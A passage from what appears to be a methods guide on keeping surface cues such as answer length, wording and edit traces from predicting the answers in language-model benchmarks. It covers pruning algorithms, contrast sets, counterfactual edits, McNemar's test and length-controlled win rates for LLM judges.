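The model's overall accuracy is 74%. The effect of each cue is the model's average accuracy in the four cells where the cue points to the answer, minus its average in the four where it doesn't. The model scores 95% when the answer is the longer string and 53.5% when it is the shorter, a gap of 41.5 points. The gap is 7.5 points for the last digit (78% against 70.5%) and 3.5 points for position (76% against 72.5%).

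Each of these averages covers 200 items, so the standard error of a gap is about 4 points. The length effect is clear, the last-digit effect is borderline, and the position effect could easily be noise. A single cell of 50 items has a standard error of up to 7 points, so the difference between 62% and 56% is very weak evidence of a real effect. Because the cells are equal in size, one cue's effect doesn't distort the gap measured for another. If most of the long answers had also come first, part of the length effect would have shown up as a position effect.

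The results in the cells don't show why the model chooses longer strings. It may be comparing the decimals as software version numbers, in which 9.11 comes after 9.8 because 11 is more than 8. On most items, this gives the same answer as choosing the longer string. The two rules give different answers on pairs such as 9.8 and 9.05, where 9.05 is longer but 9.8 is the later version because 8 is more than 5. Only about 15% of the possible pairs in the third row separate the rules this way, or seven or eight items per cell, so telling the two explanations apart would require writing more of them.

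### Pruning an existing set

Often the items already exist and writing more isn't practical, perhaps because experts would have to check every new answer. Researchers can then delete items until the cues stop predicting the answer. Psychologists sometimes match groups this way. *Group-matching algorithms for subjects and items* (Kiss, Gorman and van Santen, 2021) describes how to remove members from existing groups until the groups are statistically similar on the chosen measures.

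Namjoo and colleagues developed a similar procedure, Audit-Prune, to remove the leak that their six-feature audit had found in TruthfulQA. Audit-Prune gives each question's pair of answers a score for how strongly the pair reinforces the overall pattern:

bᵢ = Σ |β_f| × |Δ_{i,f}|, summed over the features f where pair i follows the overall trend.

Here Δ_{i,f} is the difference between the correct and incorrect answer on feature f, in standard deviations, and β_f is the weight that the audit's classifier gives that feature. Correct answers in TruthfulQA tend to have more negations and to be slightly longer. Suppose the weight is 0.8 for negations and 0.1 for word count, and the correct answer in one pair is 2 standard deviations higher on negations and 1 lower on word count. Negations add 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the score, and word count adds nothing because the difference in length goes against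 the trend.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Fit the classifier and compute every pair's score.
2. Remove the pair with the highest score.
3. Refit the classifier on the remaining pairs, recompute the scores, and repeat until the cross-validated AUROC is no higher than a chosen threshold, here 0.53.
4. Go through the removed pairs and put back any whose return keeps the AUROC at or below the threshold. Repeat until no more can return.

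Cutting TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 lowered the six-feature classifier's AUROC from 0.715 to 0.528 and its accuracy to 52.2%. The leak is still detectable, but only barely (p = 0.048).

Refitting and putting pairs back both matter. When Namjoo and colleagues computed the scores only once and removed pairs in that fixed order, the AUROC never fell below 0.58, no matter how many they removed. The algorithm had removed and then restored 89 of the 476 pairs in the final set. This set isn't the largest possible clean set, because the algorithm removes one pair at a time and can miss better combinations. At a looser threshold of 0.55, a variant with a different score kept 559 pairs, compared with 492 for the standard version.

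Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether cleaning TruthfulQA makes it better training data for truth classifiers. They trained classifiers on the representations of nine models, using either the full set or the cleaned one, and tested them on the new pairs in which the usual surface cues point to the false answer. Cleaning raised accuracy for eight of the nine models, and five of the gains were statistically significant. The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B improved from 26.7% to 45.0%, still below chance, so cleaning had apparently not removed everything misleading. On ordinary factual questions, accuracy did not change significantly for any of the nine.

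### Filtering by embeddings

Audit-Prune can remove only the cues on its list. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, an algorithm that works without such a list. It uses a language model to represent each item as an *embedding*, a series of numbers, and removes the items whose labels a simple classifier can predict from those numbers.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied the AFLite algorithm to SNLI. They first trained RoBERTa on a random 10% of the data, set those items aside, and used the model to compute embeddings for the rest. They then split the remaining items at random many times, each time fitting a linear classifier on one part and predicting the labels of the other. An item's predictability is the share of its predicted labels that are correct. AFLite removes the most predictable items, fits new classifiers on what is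 left, and repeats this until few items are predictable enough to remove or the set reaches a minimum size.

RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6% when it was trained and tested on the filtered data. Filtering had cut the training data from 550,000 items to 92,000, but training on a random 92,000 items gave 88.3%, so the smaller training set explains little of the drop. Accuracy from the hypothesis alone fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so AFLite removed many of the annotators' cues, though evidently not all, without anyone having to specify them.

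Filtering less strictly, to 182,000 items, also produced better training data. On HANS items where the hypothesis doesn't follow, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 88.4% to 94.1% for lexical overlap, from 28.2% to 46.3% for subsequences and from 21.7% to 38.5% for constituents. These gains are hard to explain unless filtering removed some of the shortcuts.

AFLite's drawback is that it can't distinguish items that are predictable because they contain a cue from items that are predictable because they are easy. Human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuinely easy examples.

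Namjoo and colleagues compared the two methods on TruthfulQA. With 476 pairs left, a classifier using their six features had an AUROC of 0.603 after AFLite, 0.528 after Audit-Prune and 0.715 after random deletion. The comparison favours Audit-Prune because that method works by minimising this AUROC. Still, it shows that an embedding-based filter such as AFLite can leave much of a simple, known cue in place. Testing fairly whether Audit-Prune leaves cues that AFLite would remove would need a classifier that isn't limited to the six features.

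### What pruning costs

The most obvious cost is precision. With 476 pairs instead of 790, the standard error of an accuracy is about 29% larger.

Pruning may also change the mix of items. The cleaned version of TruthfulQA keeps 78 of 100 pairs on general misconceptions, but only 6 of 22 on superstitions, 3 of 16 on nutrition and 1 of 10 on politics. All 37 categories kept at least one pair, and Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as broad. Superstitions probably lost so many pairs because the true answer is so often that nothing will happen. A score on the cleaned set is therefore weak evidence about superstitions, and weighting the categories can't fix that when one politics question would have to stand for ten.

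The cleaned set ranked 14 small and medium-sized models much as the full set did, with a rank correlation of 0.915. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% fell below 0.915, so pruning may have changed the ranking slightly more than removing items at random would. Such a change isn't necessarily bad, since some models may have relied on the cues more than others.

Another problem with filtering on one model's embeddings is that it selects items that are hard for that model. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered the evaluation items of four datasets with AFLite, using embeddings from each of 18 models in turn. Stronger filtering models generally left harder items. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI evaluation set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the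 strongest model.

The ranking of the models also changed with the filter. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters left all the scores between about 35% and 45%, where a few items can move a model several places, so some of the changes in rank are noise. But models also did disproportionately badly when the filter used the same pretrained model, so a ranking on the filtered items can be unfair to the model used for filtering.

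Human annotators had also disagreed more often about the labels of the surviving items. People can reasonably read a sentence in different ways, so such disagreement isn't always error. When a filtered set has many of these items, a model can lose points for giving an answer that some annotators also gave.

Filtering can also overcorrect. The weakest models in the study did slightly better on three of the four datasets when a stronger model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues suggest that this may be because a weak filter removes the items on which an easy shortcut works and keeps those on which it fails. A weak model that uses the same shortcut then scores below chance. In such a set q is below 0.5, so the cue is informative again, but in the opposite direction.

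## How are matched pairs and counterfactual edits made, and how are they scored?

Matched pairs balance cues two items at a time, whereas crossing and pruning balance them over a whole set. The two inputs in a *matched pair* are alike in every listed respect except the one under study. Researchers often make the second input by a *counterfactual edit*, a small change to the first. VQA 2.0, which has two photographs for each question, is built from matched pairs.

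The answer to "Ana has 3 red pens and 5 blue pens. Does she have more red than blue?" is no. Swapping the 3 and the 5 changes the answer to yes but keeps the length and the words the same. A solver that ignores word order gives both versions the same answer, so it gets one right and one wrong. On 200 such pairs, it would answer 200 of the 400 items correctly but never both items in a pair.

### Changing the answer or changing the cue

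*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two tests. A *sensitivity test* makes the smallest change that alters the correct answer, as in the swap above, and shows whether a model responds to what determines that answer. An *invariance test* changes a cue that shouldn't affect the correct answer, to see whether the model responds to it anyway.

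The pens need both. A solver that says "yes" whenever the first number is larger passes the swap without connecting any number to a colour. Reversing the order of the colours exposes it:

| Ana has | Correct answer | "Yes" if the first number is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 red pens and 5 blue pens | No | No |
| 5 red pens and 3 blue pens | Yes | Yes |
| 5 blue pens and 3 red pens | No | Yes |
| 3 blue pens and 5 red pens | Yes | No |

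These four versions still leave a shortcut, because "5 red" always goes with "yes". Other items have to pair 5 red pens with, say, 8 blue ones.

Invariance tests have a more obvious weakness. A model that answers "no" to everything passes all of them.

### Counting pairs

When an edit flips a yes/no answer, the natural score is the share of pairs in which a model gets both items right. Random guessing gets 25% of pairs right, and always giving the same answer gets none. A score below 25% therefore suggests that the model is giving both items the same answer rather than guessing.

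Item accuracy only loosely determines the pair score. A model that gets 80% of the originals and 80% of the edited items right could get both right in as few as 60% of pairs, if its mistakes fall in different pairs, or as many as 80%, if they fall in the same ones.

The items in a pair aren't independent, so 200 pairs don't give the precision of 400 separate items. For n pairs, with item accuracy p and a correlation ρ between correctness on the two items, the standard error of item accuracy is

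√(p(1 − p)(1 + ρ) / 2n).

With p = 0.5 and n = 200, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points if ρ = 0 and 3.5 if ρ = 1. The solver that ignores word order always gets exactly half of the items right, so ρ = −1 and its standard error is zero.

### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) extended the idea from pairs to small groups. An expert takes an item from an existing test set and writes a few similar items, usually with different answers, to form a *contrast set*. The decision boundary in the title separates inputs with one answer from inputs with another. A biased data set may leave large regions of inputs empty, so a model with a much simpler boundary can still do well on it. Nobody can fill every gap, but an expert can check where the boundary runs near a particular item.

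One original example in their collection pairs two photographs with the statement that two similarly-colored chow dogs in similar poses are face to face in one of them. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three" or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored" makes the statement false. Replacing one of the photographs while keeping the statement also makes it false.

*Contrast consistency* is the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten data sets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The figures for four of them are percentages:

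| Data set | Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Consistency isn't comparable across datasets with different set sizes, because a larger set gives a model more chances to fail. NLVR2 has about three items per set and BoolQ about six, so guessing would get every item right in roughly 12% of NLVR2 sets and under 2% of BoolQ sets.

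The figures for IMDb and UD English are easier to interpret because each original has one edited item. On IMDb, the two error rates (6.2% and 15.8%) add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the 22.2% of pairs with a mistake, so the model hardly ever got both reviews in a pair wrong. In nearly every failed pair, it gave both reviews the same label.

UD English contains sentences such as "They demanded talks with great urgency", where the final phrase describes the demanding. If the sentence ends "with local US commanders" instead, the phrase describes the talks. The parser that Gardner and colleagues tested scored 95.7% on a standard parsing benchmark, but its consistency on UD English was 17.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing between two attachments. They conclude that the parser mostly chose an attachment based on words such as "demanded talks with" and ignored the words that followed.

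Models might score lower on the edited items because those items are harder. To check this, the researchers who had not written the items answered some of them from four data sets. Their accuracy was 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals, so difficulty explains little of the models' losses on most of these sets.

An edit usually took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items, though parsing examples took 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who designed the data set make the edits without looking at a model's answers, since the edits could end up targeting that model's particular weaknesses. They also recommend recording what each edit changes, which allows scores to be compared by type of edit. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, a model scored 67.5 on questions with an added reasoning step but 47.3 on questions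 with reordered events.

### Edited pairs as training data

Training on pairs that reveal shortcuts might also keep models from learning them. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that negative ones became positive and vice versa. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One changed "3 stars" to "8 stars", and another changed a "fantastic" world to one that was "supposed to be fantastic". The originals and revisions together are called *counterfactually augmented data*.

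Any word the workers leave unchanged appears once in a positive review and once in a negative one, so it stops predicting the label without anyone having to list the cues. In the original reviews, "romantic" predicted praise and "horror" predicted criticism, but neither predicted the label in the combined data.

A linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews scored 80.0% on original test reviews and 51.0% on revised ones. Training on both kinds raised these scores to 83.7% and 87.3%. It also helped on text from other sources. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews after training on the combined set, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of original reviews.

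For natural language inference, workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs. When Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier on the revised hypotheses alone, it scored 34.2% on the revised test set, below the 34.6% from always choosing the most common label.

#### The dispute over generalization

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 inference items from the first study (1,700 originals and their edited versions) and, separately, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI items. The augmented data did no better on MNLI, whose texts come from other sources. It did beat the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits helped somewhat, but adding the same number of ordinary items would have helped just as much.

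RoBERTa did worse on one kind of challenge item after training on data augmented with the edits than after training on the 1,700 originals alone. These items add "and false is not true" to a hypothesis, which introduces a "not" without changing the meaning.

Part of the reason is that the augmented data was less varied. It contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data, because an edited sentence repeats most of the original.

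Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a deeper problem. The method that removes "horror" as a predictor of sentiment can also remove useful evidence. Suppose the premise mentions two children eating a pizza, and a worker changes the hypothesis from "The two children near the lady are eating something" to "The two children near the lady are drinking something". Only the verb differs, so only the verb can explain the change of label. The number of children also matters to inference, but "two" appears with both labels, as an irrelevant cue would, so it stops being evidence about entailment.

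Joshi and He prove, for a simple linear model, that editing too small a share of the relevant features can make a model perform worse than not editing at all. They found the same effect in RoBERTa, which they trained on sets of 1,400 SNLI items, either all ordinary or 700 originals with 700 edits of a single type. After training on edits that only inserted words, RoBERTa scored 79.3% on test items of the same type, compared with 74.9% after training on ordinary data. But on items with an added or removed negation, it scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3%. When they kept the amount of data fixed and mixed in more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose.

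They also explain the result on negation. Among hypotheses with a negation word, the share of contradictions was even higher in the augmented data than in the originals.

Later work has tried to fix the training method instead of the edits. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added an objective that pulls together the representations of items with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. The model must therefore tell each item apart from many unrelated ones, which requires more than the edited words. This method beat the earlier ones on three of four outside data sets, both for sentiment and for inference.

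None of this is a strong reason against using edited pairs as tests. Narrow edits mislead a model that trains on them, but they only make a test less thorough, because the model doesn't learn from the test. Huang and colleagues still recommend edited pairs for evaluation. The pairs have to stay out of the training data, or a model could learn the editors' habits.

### How often should an edit change the label?

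In the 2021 paper that introduced their word-by-word test, Gardner and colleagues also worked out when editing removes the correlation between a word and a label. Suppose an editor draws items at random from a biased set, changes them and labels the results. If the chance of changing a word is independent of the chance of changing the label, and of what happens to other words, the word carries no information in the edited items only if at least one of three conditions holds:

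- The word carried no information in the original set.
- Among edited items that contain the word, the edit changed the label half of the time.
- Every edit removes the word where it was present and adds it where it was absent.

The last condition isn't practical, because it would mean adding every missing word to every item. So the advice is to change the label about half the time.

For example, suppose that 75% of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive, that editors always leave the word in, and that they change the label with probability s. The positive share among the edited reviews is then

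0.75(1 − s) + 0.25s = 0.75 − 0.5s.

This is 0.5 when s = 0.5. When s = 1, it is 0.25, so "amazing" now predicts a negative review.

The result applies to edited items on their own. If each original stays in the set with its edited version, the share of positive labels is the average of 0.75 and 0.75 − 0.5s, which reaches 0.5 only when s = 1. Balancing the labels therefore requires changing the label in every edit if the set keeps complete pairs, as in the film-review data, and in half of the edits if it drops the originals.

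The independence assumption rarely holds, as Gardner and colleagues stress. In the BoolQ contrast set they examined, edits changed the answer 42.9% of the time for the median word, and almost no word in the edited questions still predicted the answer significantly, though with only 339 edited questions the test would miss mild correlations. In the IMDb contrast set, edits always changed the label, and words predicted it about as well as before. That makes sense for words about quality, because people who turn a bad review into a good one tend to insert "great" and "best", so these words change along with the label and still predict it. Gardner and colleagues treat their result as a guideline and advise checking the edited data for correlations as it comes in.

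### Minimal pairs in grammar

Linguists have long compared sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". A language model can be tested on such a pair without being asked a question. It assigns each sentence a probability, the product of each token's probability given the preceding tokens, and passes if the grammatical sentence gets the higher one. Guessing scores 50% because each pair yields one comparison between two sentences.

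BLiMP, a widely used English collection, has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena, according to *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025). A program generated the pairs from templates, and English speakers then checked them.

The main objection is that probability reflects more than grammar. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) lists word frequency, sentence length, plausibility and world knowledge as other influences. A pair holds most of these fixed, but not the frequency of the word that changes. A model could give "like" a higher probability than "likes" because "like" is more common. Adding the reverse pair, "This dog likes to jump" and "This dog like to jump", helps because a model that always gives "like" the higher probability will get one comparison right and the other wrong.

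Li and Kim tested 25 open models on BLiMP, and all scored above chance, including one with only 14 million parameters. So English agreement is no longer a very demanding test, but other constructions and languages can be. *BLiMPPI* (2026) covers polarity items, which are words such as "ever" that need a suitable context, like a negation. On its 1,771 Dutch pairs, Gemma 27B scored 95.8% and OLMo 32B scored 68.7%. On the Dutch part of an earlier multilingual set, they scored 97.6% and 90.8%.

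EuroLLM 9B scored 6.4% on the 47 Icelandic polarity pairs. Even with so few pairs, guessing can't explain a score so far below 50%. Something other than grammar must consistently make the wrong sentence more probable.

Researchers also use minimal pairs as clean and corrupted prompts when they trace a computation inside a model.

### Mathematics problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a public set of grade-school word problems, so a model may have seen the questions and answers during training. Changing the names in a problem is an invariance test, since the answer stays the same. Changing the numbers usually changes the answer, so a memorised answer no longer helps. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a fall in accuracy could mean either that the model had memorised the original answers or that the new problems are harder.

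*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) describes 677 pairs of GSM8K problems, 341 with new names and 336 with numbers in another format, such as "60 percent" for "60%". It counts a *flip* when a model gets the original right and the variant wrong. Any change to a prompt can change the result on a borderline problem in either direction, so cases where the model gets the original wrong and the variant right also need to be counted. They show how much of the flipping happens by chance.

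#### McNemar's test

McNemar's test compares the two directions. Suppose a model attempts 200 problems with their original names and again with new ones:

| | New names: right | New names: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original: right** | 140 | 30 |
| **Original: wrong** | 10 | 20 |

Accuracy falls from 85% to 75%. The 160 problems with the same result both times don't help to tell whether the names matter. If they didn't, the other 40 should split about evenly. With b = 30 and c = 10, the test statistic is

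(b − c)² / (b + c) = 20² / 40 = 10.

A value this high would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. A test that treated the two sets of 200 answers as unrelated would give a probability of about 1.2%, so pairing makes the evidence stronger. If the split had been 20 and 20, the statistic would have been zero. The model would still have been unstable, but new names wouldn't have lowered its accuracy.

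McNemar's test is the wrong tool for edits that flip the answer. Suppose a model says "no" to both questions in each of 200 pairs of pen questions, and "no" is the right answer for half of the originals. It gets only the original right in 100 pairs and only the edited version right in the other 100. These counts are equal, so the test statistic is zero and gives no sign of a problem, but the pair score is 0% because the model never gets both questions in a pair right.

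#### Results for recent models

GSM-Symbolic (2025) makes variants of GSM8K problems, mainly by changing names or numbers, and its developers reported that accuracy fell on them. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines this result with a statistical model that accounts for repeated use of the same problems. When each language model was tested separately, 8 of 20 showed a significant difference between originals and variants. Chance alone would produce about one such result at the usual 5% level, so part of the effect is probably real. But for five of those eight models, the difference was not significant under any of four other prompt formats.

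Larger changes have clearer effects. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports that all 14 models tested, including reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were significantly less accurate on variants that changed the problems' meaning more deeply. These variants may also be harder, so the drop in accuracy is weaker evidence of memorisation than a drop from changing only the names would be.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8% and Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%. All the models handled changes of wording fairly well. The open-weight models lost the most accuracy on distorted syntax and on text rearranged into visual patterns, which may reflect trouble reading strange formats more than trouble with mathematics.

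### How edits go wrong

#### Traces of the edit

Edited text can be recognisable as edited. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original film reviews from revised ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Knowing that a review was revised doesn't by itself reveal its label, because half of the reviews in each group are positive.

The trace of editing can still help a model when combined with another cue. A classifier trained only on the parts of the original reviews that workers had left alone could predict the original label 58% to 60% of the time. A model could therefore guess the original label from words such as "horror", and reverse the guess if the review looked edited. The trace was much weaker in inference pairs, where BERT scored at best 69.7% at telling revised text from original, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "revised".

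Traces of editing are a bigger problem when every edit changes the label in the same direction. In the contrast set about the chow dogs, the original is true and every edited version is false, so a model could answer correctly just by detecting which versions were edited. Starting from false originals as often as true ones prevents this.

#### Labels that no longer hold

A small edit can change the answer when it shouldn't, or fail to change it when it should. Kaushik and colleagues rejected about 2% of the revised reviews. For the inference data, they had three other workers check each pair and discarded about 9%. Checks like these can shrink a set a lot, but they also show how far to trust it. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a set of Romanian minimal pairs, kept 493 pairs after validation, and people chose the intended sentence 96% of the time.

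A generated question can be fluent and still have the wrong label. In *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021) used a language model to write variants of factual questions. Of 100 variants they checked, 96% were fluent, but in about 30% of a sample, the passage didn't contain an answer or the listed answer was wrong. They then kept only the questions for which at least five of six other models gave the listed answer, and about 25% of those were still faulty. Even a perfect model would appear to fail about a quarter of the pairs made from such questions.

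#### Unnatural or ill-defined changes

Adding "and false is not true" to a hypothesis preserves its meaning, but nobody writes that way, so a model may fail because the sentence is odd rather than because of the negation. For other changes, it isn't clear what should stay fixed. Feder and colleagues give the example of rewriting an American text in British English. "Colors" should become "colours", but should "congress" become "parliament"? They add that even a fluent writer would struggle to turn a book review into a restaurant review while leaving everything else the same.

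Automatic checks can catch some faulty edits. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) includes a variant meant to preserve meaning only if it keeps the original numbers and answer and passes a validity check for its type of change.

#### The habits of a model that writes the edits

Language models make edits easily, but their output is repetitive, as Proebsting and Poliak found with GPT-4's hypotheses. A model told to avoid one cue may introduce another. Feder and colleagues warn that this can happen when people or programs rewrite inference items to remove negation.

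Gardner and colleagues point out that editing an item so that its correct answer changes usually requires a model that can already do the task. Where the model can't, it will mislabel exactly the items that would be most useful. Filtering by agreement among models, as Paranjape and colleagues did, removes some bad labels, but it makes the problem worse in one respect because it also removes any correct item that most of the filtering models get wrong.

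## How is length kept from standing in for the answer?

Swapping the two numbers in the pens question keeps its length the same, but most other ways of producing right and wrong answers make them differ in length. An invented answer often includes supporting detail, and a friendly reply has pleasantries that a curt one lacks. Length therefore tends to correlate with whatever a study is testing, and it is one of the easiest properties for a model to pick up.

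### Characters, words, tokens and steps

Answer options that match on one measure of length can differ on another. Suppose a quiz asks how long a year is and offers "365 days" and "Two days". Each option has two words and eight characters. Llama 3.1 uses one token for any number of up to three digits, so both options are two tokens long. Qwen3 uses one token per digit, so the first option has four tokens and the second has two. If the right answers in the quiz contain more numerals than the wrong ones, token count predicts the answer for Qwen3 but may not for Llama. Researchers therefore have to count tokens separately for each model they test.

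The number of reasoning steps is separate from the length of the text. "What is 17 × 24?" is shorter than most one-step word problems but takes more steps to solve. Steps are part of a problem's difficulty, so researchers usually want to vary them while keeping the length of the text the same.

### How length gets into data and labels

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) was the first to document the length gap in HaluEval QA (11.2 words for invented answers, 2.3 for accurate ones), and found that wrong answers also tend to be longer when models answer questions normally. It compared length with several hallucination detectors, which score how likely an answer is to be invented. The table gives the average AUROC over three sets of questions.

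| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model finds its own answer) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy (how much ten answers differ in meaning) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore (how much the activations for ten answers differ) | 0.747 | 0.694 |

For Mistral, average length did better than perplexity and Eigenscore. Eigenscore also correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may largely be a compute-heavy way of measuring length.

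Length can also affect the labels. Many studies of hallucination label an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, is below 0.3. Suppose the reference has two words and a correct answer of n words contains both in order. The matching share is 2/n for the answer and 1 for the reference. ROUGE-L is the harmonic mean of these shares, 4/(n + 2), which falls below 0.3 once n reaches 12. A correct answer in a full sentence can therefore be labeled a hallucination, and a detector that tracks length will score well against these labels.

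On one set of questions, Eigenscore's AUROC for Mistral was 0.873 with ROUGE labels but 0.669 with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed much better with human annotators. In another experiment, *The Illusion of Progress* repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. With ROUGE labels, the AUROC on the same questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

In the warmth dataset described earlier, the warm reply is the longer one 79.5% of the time, and warm replies are 7.7 words longer on average across all 1,000 prompts. The developers used these replies to compute a *steering vector*, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, by subtracting the average activation for very cold replies from the average for very warm ones. They tried to constrain length, but *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* explains that this only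 partly worked because people often express coldness by being brief.

Word count alone sorted the replies into cold, neutral and warm with 48.3% accuracy, compared with 40% for always choosing the most common class. This small gain probably understates the length problem for the steering vector. Word count is a poor guide across prompts because different prompts need replies of different lengths. Averaging over 1,000 prompts cancels most of this variation and leaves the 7.7-word difference between warm and cold.

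### Matching, padding and crossing

Balancing the warmth data by deleting families of replies until the warm reply is longer in only half of them would leave about 41% of the families, by the formula for a two-valued cue. This would balance only the direction of the length difference. If warm replies were 20 words longer in half of the remaining families and 2 words shorter in the other half, they would still be 9 words longer on average. Matching item by item, with a limit on the length difference within each pair, also limits the average gap.

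Matching texts by length works only if they are still good examples of what they represent. To be as long as a warm reply, a cold one may need several dismissive remarks instead of one, so the resulting vector could represent sustained hostility more than ordinary coldness.

Padding the shorter text is another option, but the padding can itself become a cue. If a researcher lengthens short true statements by adding "as many people know", that phrase predicts truth. A safer method is to cross length with the answer by writing a padded and an unpadded version of every statement, and to use each padding phrase equally often with true and false statements. This assumes that the padding is neutral, but "as many people know" might make a false statement sound more like a common misconception, so it's worth checking several kinds of padding.

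### Adjusting win rates for length

Sometimes researchers can't redesign the texts because the texts are the outputs they want to evaluate. For example, AlpacaEval, a widely used test of chat models, gives a model 805 instructions, and a judge (GPT-4 Turbo) compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its *win rate*, the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. When GPT-4 Turbo was the model under test, its win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

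Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γₓ),

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Here d is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of this difference. The function tanh levels off, so very large differences count for little more than large ones. The number γₓ represents how hard instruction x is for the baseline, and θ, φ and ψ are weights fitted for each model.

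The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted chance of winning over all the instructions, with the length term set to zero and the other two terms kept. Suppose θ = −0.4, φ = 1 and the instruction term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76 and the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

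After the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise instruction to 51.6% with the detailed one. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, a modest gain that could be partly chance (p = 0.07).

The regression can give a misleading win rate if length differs for a reason connected with quality. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The edited answers had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled rate of 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. Penalising large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

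A less contrived problem occurs when a model nearly always writes more than the baseline. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the adjustment needs some long and some short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. Without them, the estimate at equal length is an extrapolation that depends on the regression having the right shape.

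### Are longer answers simply better?

A longer answer often says more, so removing the effect of length may remove some real quality. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length influences judges mainly through the amount of information in an answer. They had GPT-4 compare variants of its own answers. Answers repeated three times won fewer than half of their comparisons with the originals. Answers it wrote when asked for detail beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

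The copying result is good evidence that the judge doesn't reward length alone. But repetition on this scale is easy to notice, so it provides little evidence of how the judge treats padding that reads naturally. The result for detailed answers is also ambiguous because some of the added detail may have been unnecessary.

The more informative answer isn't always the better one, either. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges of answers about images and split the items by whether the more informative answer was also correct. In one benchmark, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of items, and the judges scored above 65%. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. The judges had apparently relied on informativeness much more than correctness. The same study measures length bias as accuracy when the longer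 answer is right minus accuracy when the shorter one is right, which is the gap between aligned and conflict items.

Length-controlled win rates agree slightly more with human votes than ordinary win rates do. We would expect less agreement if the adjustment mostly removed real quality, so at least part of what it removes is probably something people don't value. Still, a length-controlled win rate can be the wrong measure for someone choosing a model, who will read its answers at their natural length.

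Hu and colleagues propose a different comparison, AdapAlpaca, in which the judge compares the model's answer with a baseline answer of about the same length. Both answers then have equal room for information, and the method doesn't require a regression. It does depend on the baseline answers being equally good for their length at every length.

### Newer judges and reward models

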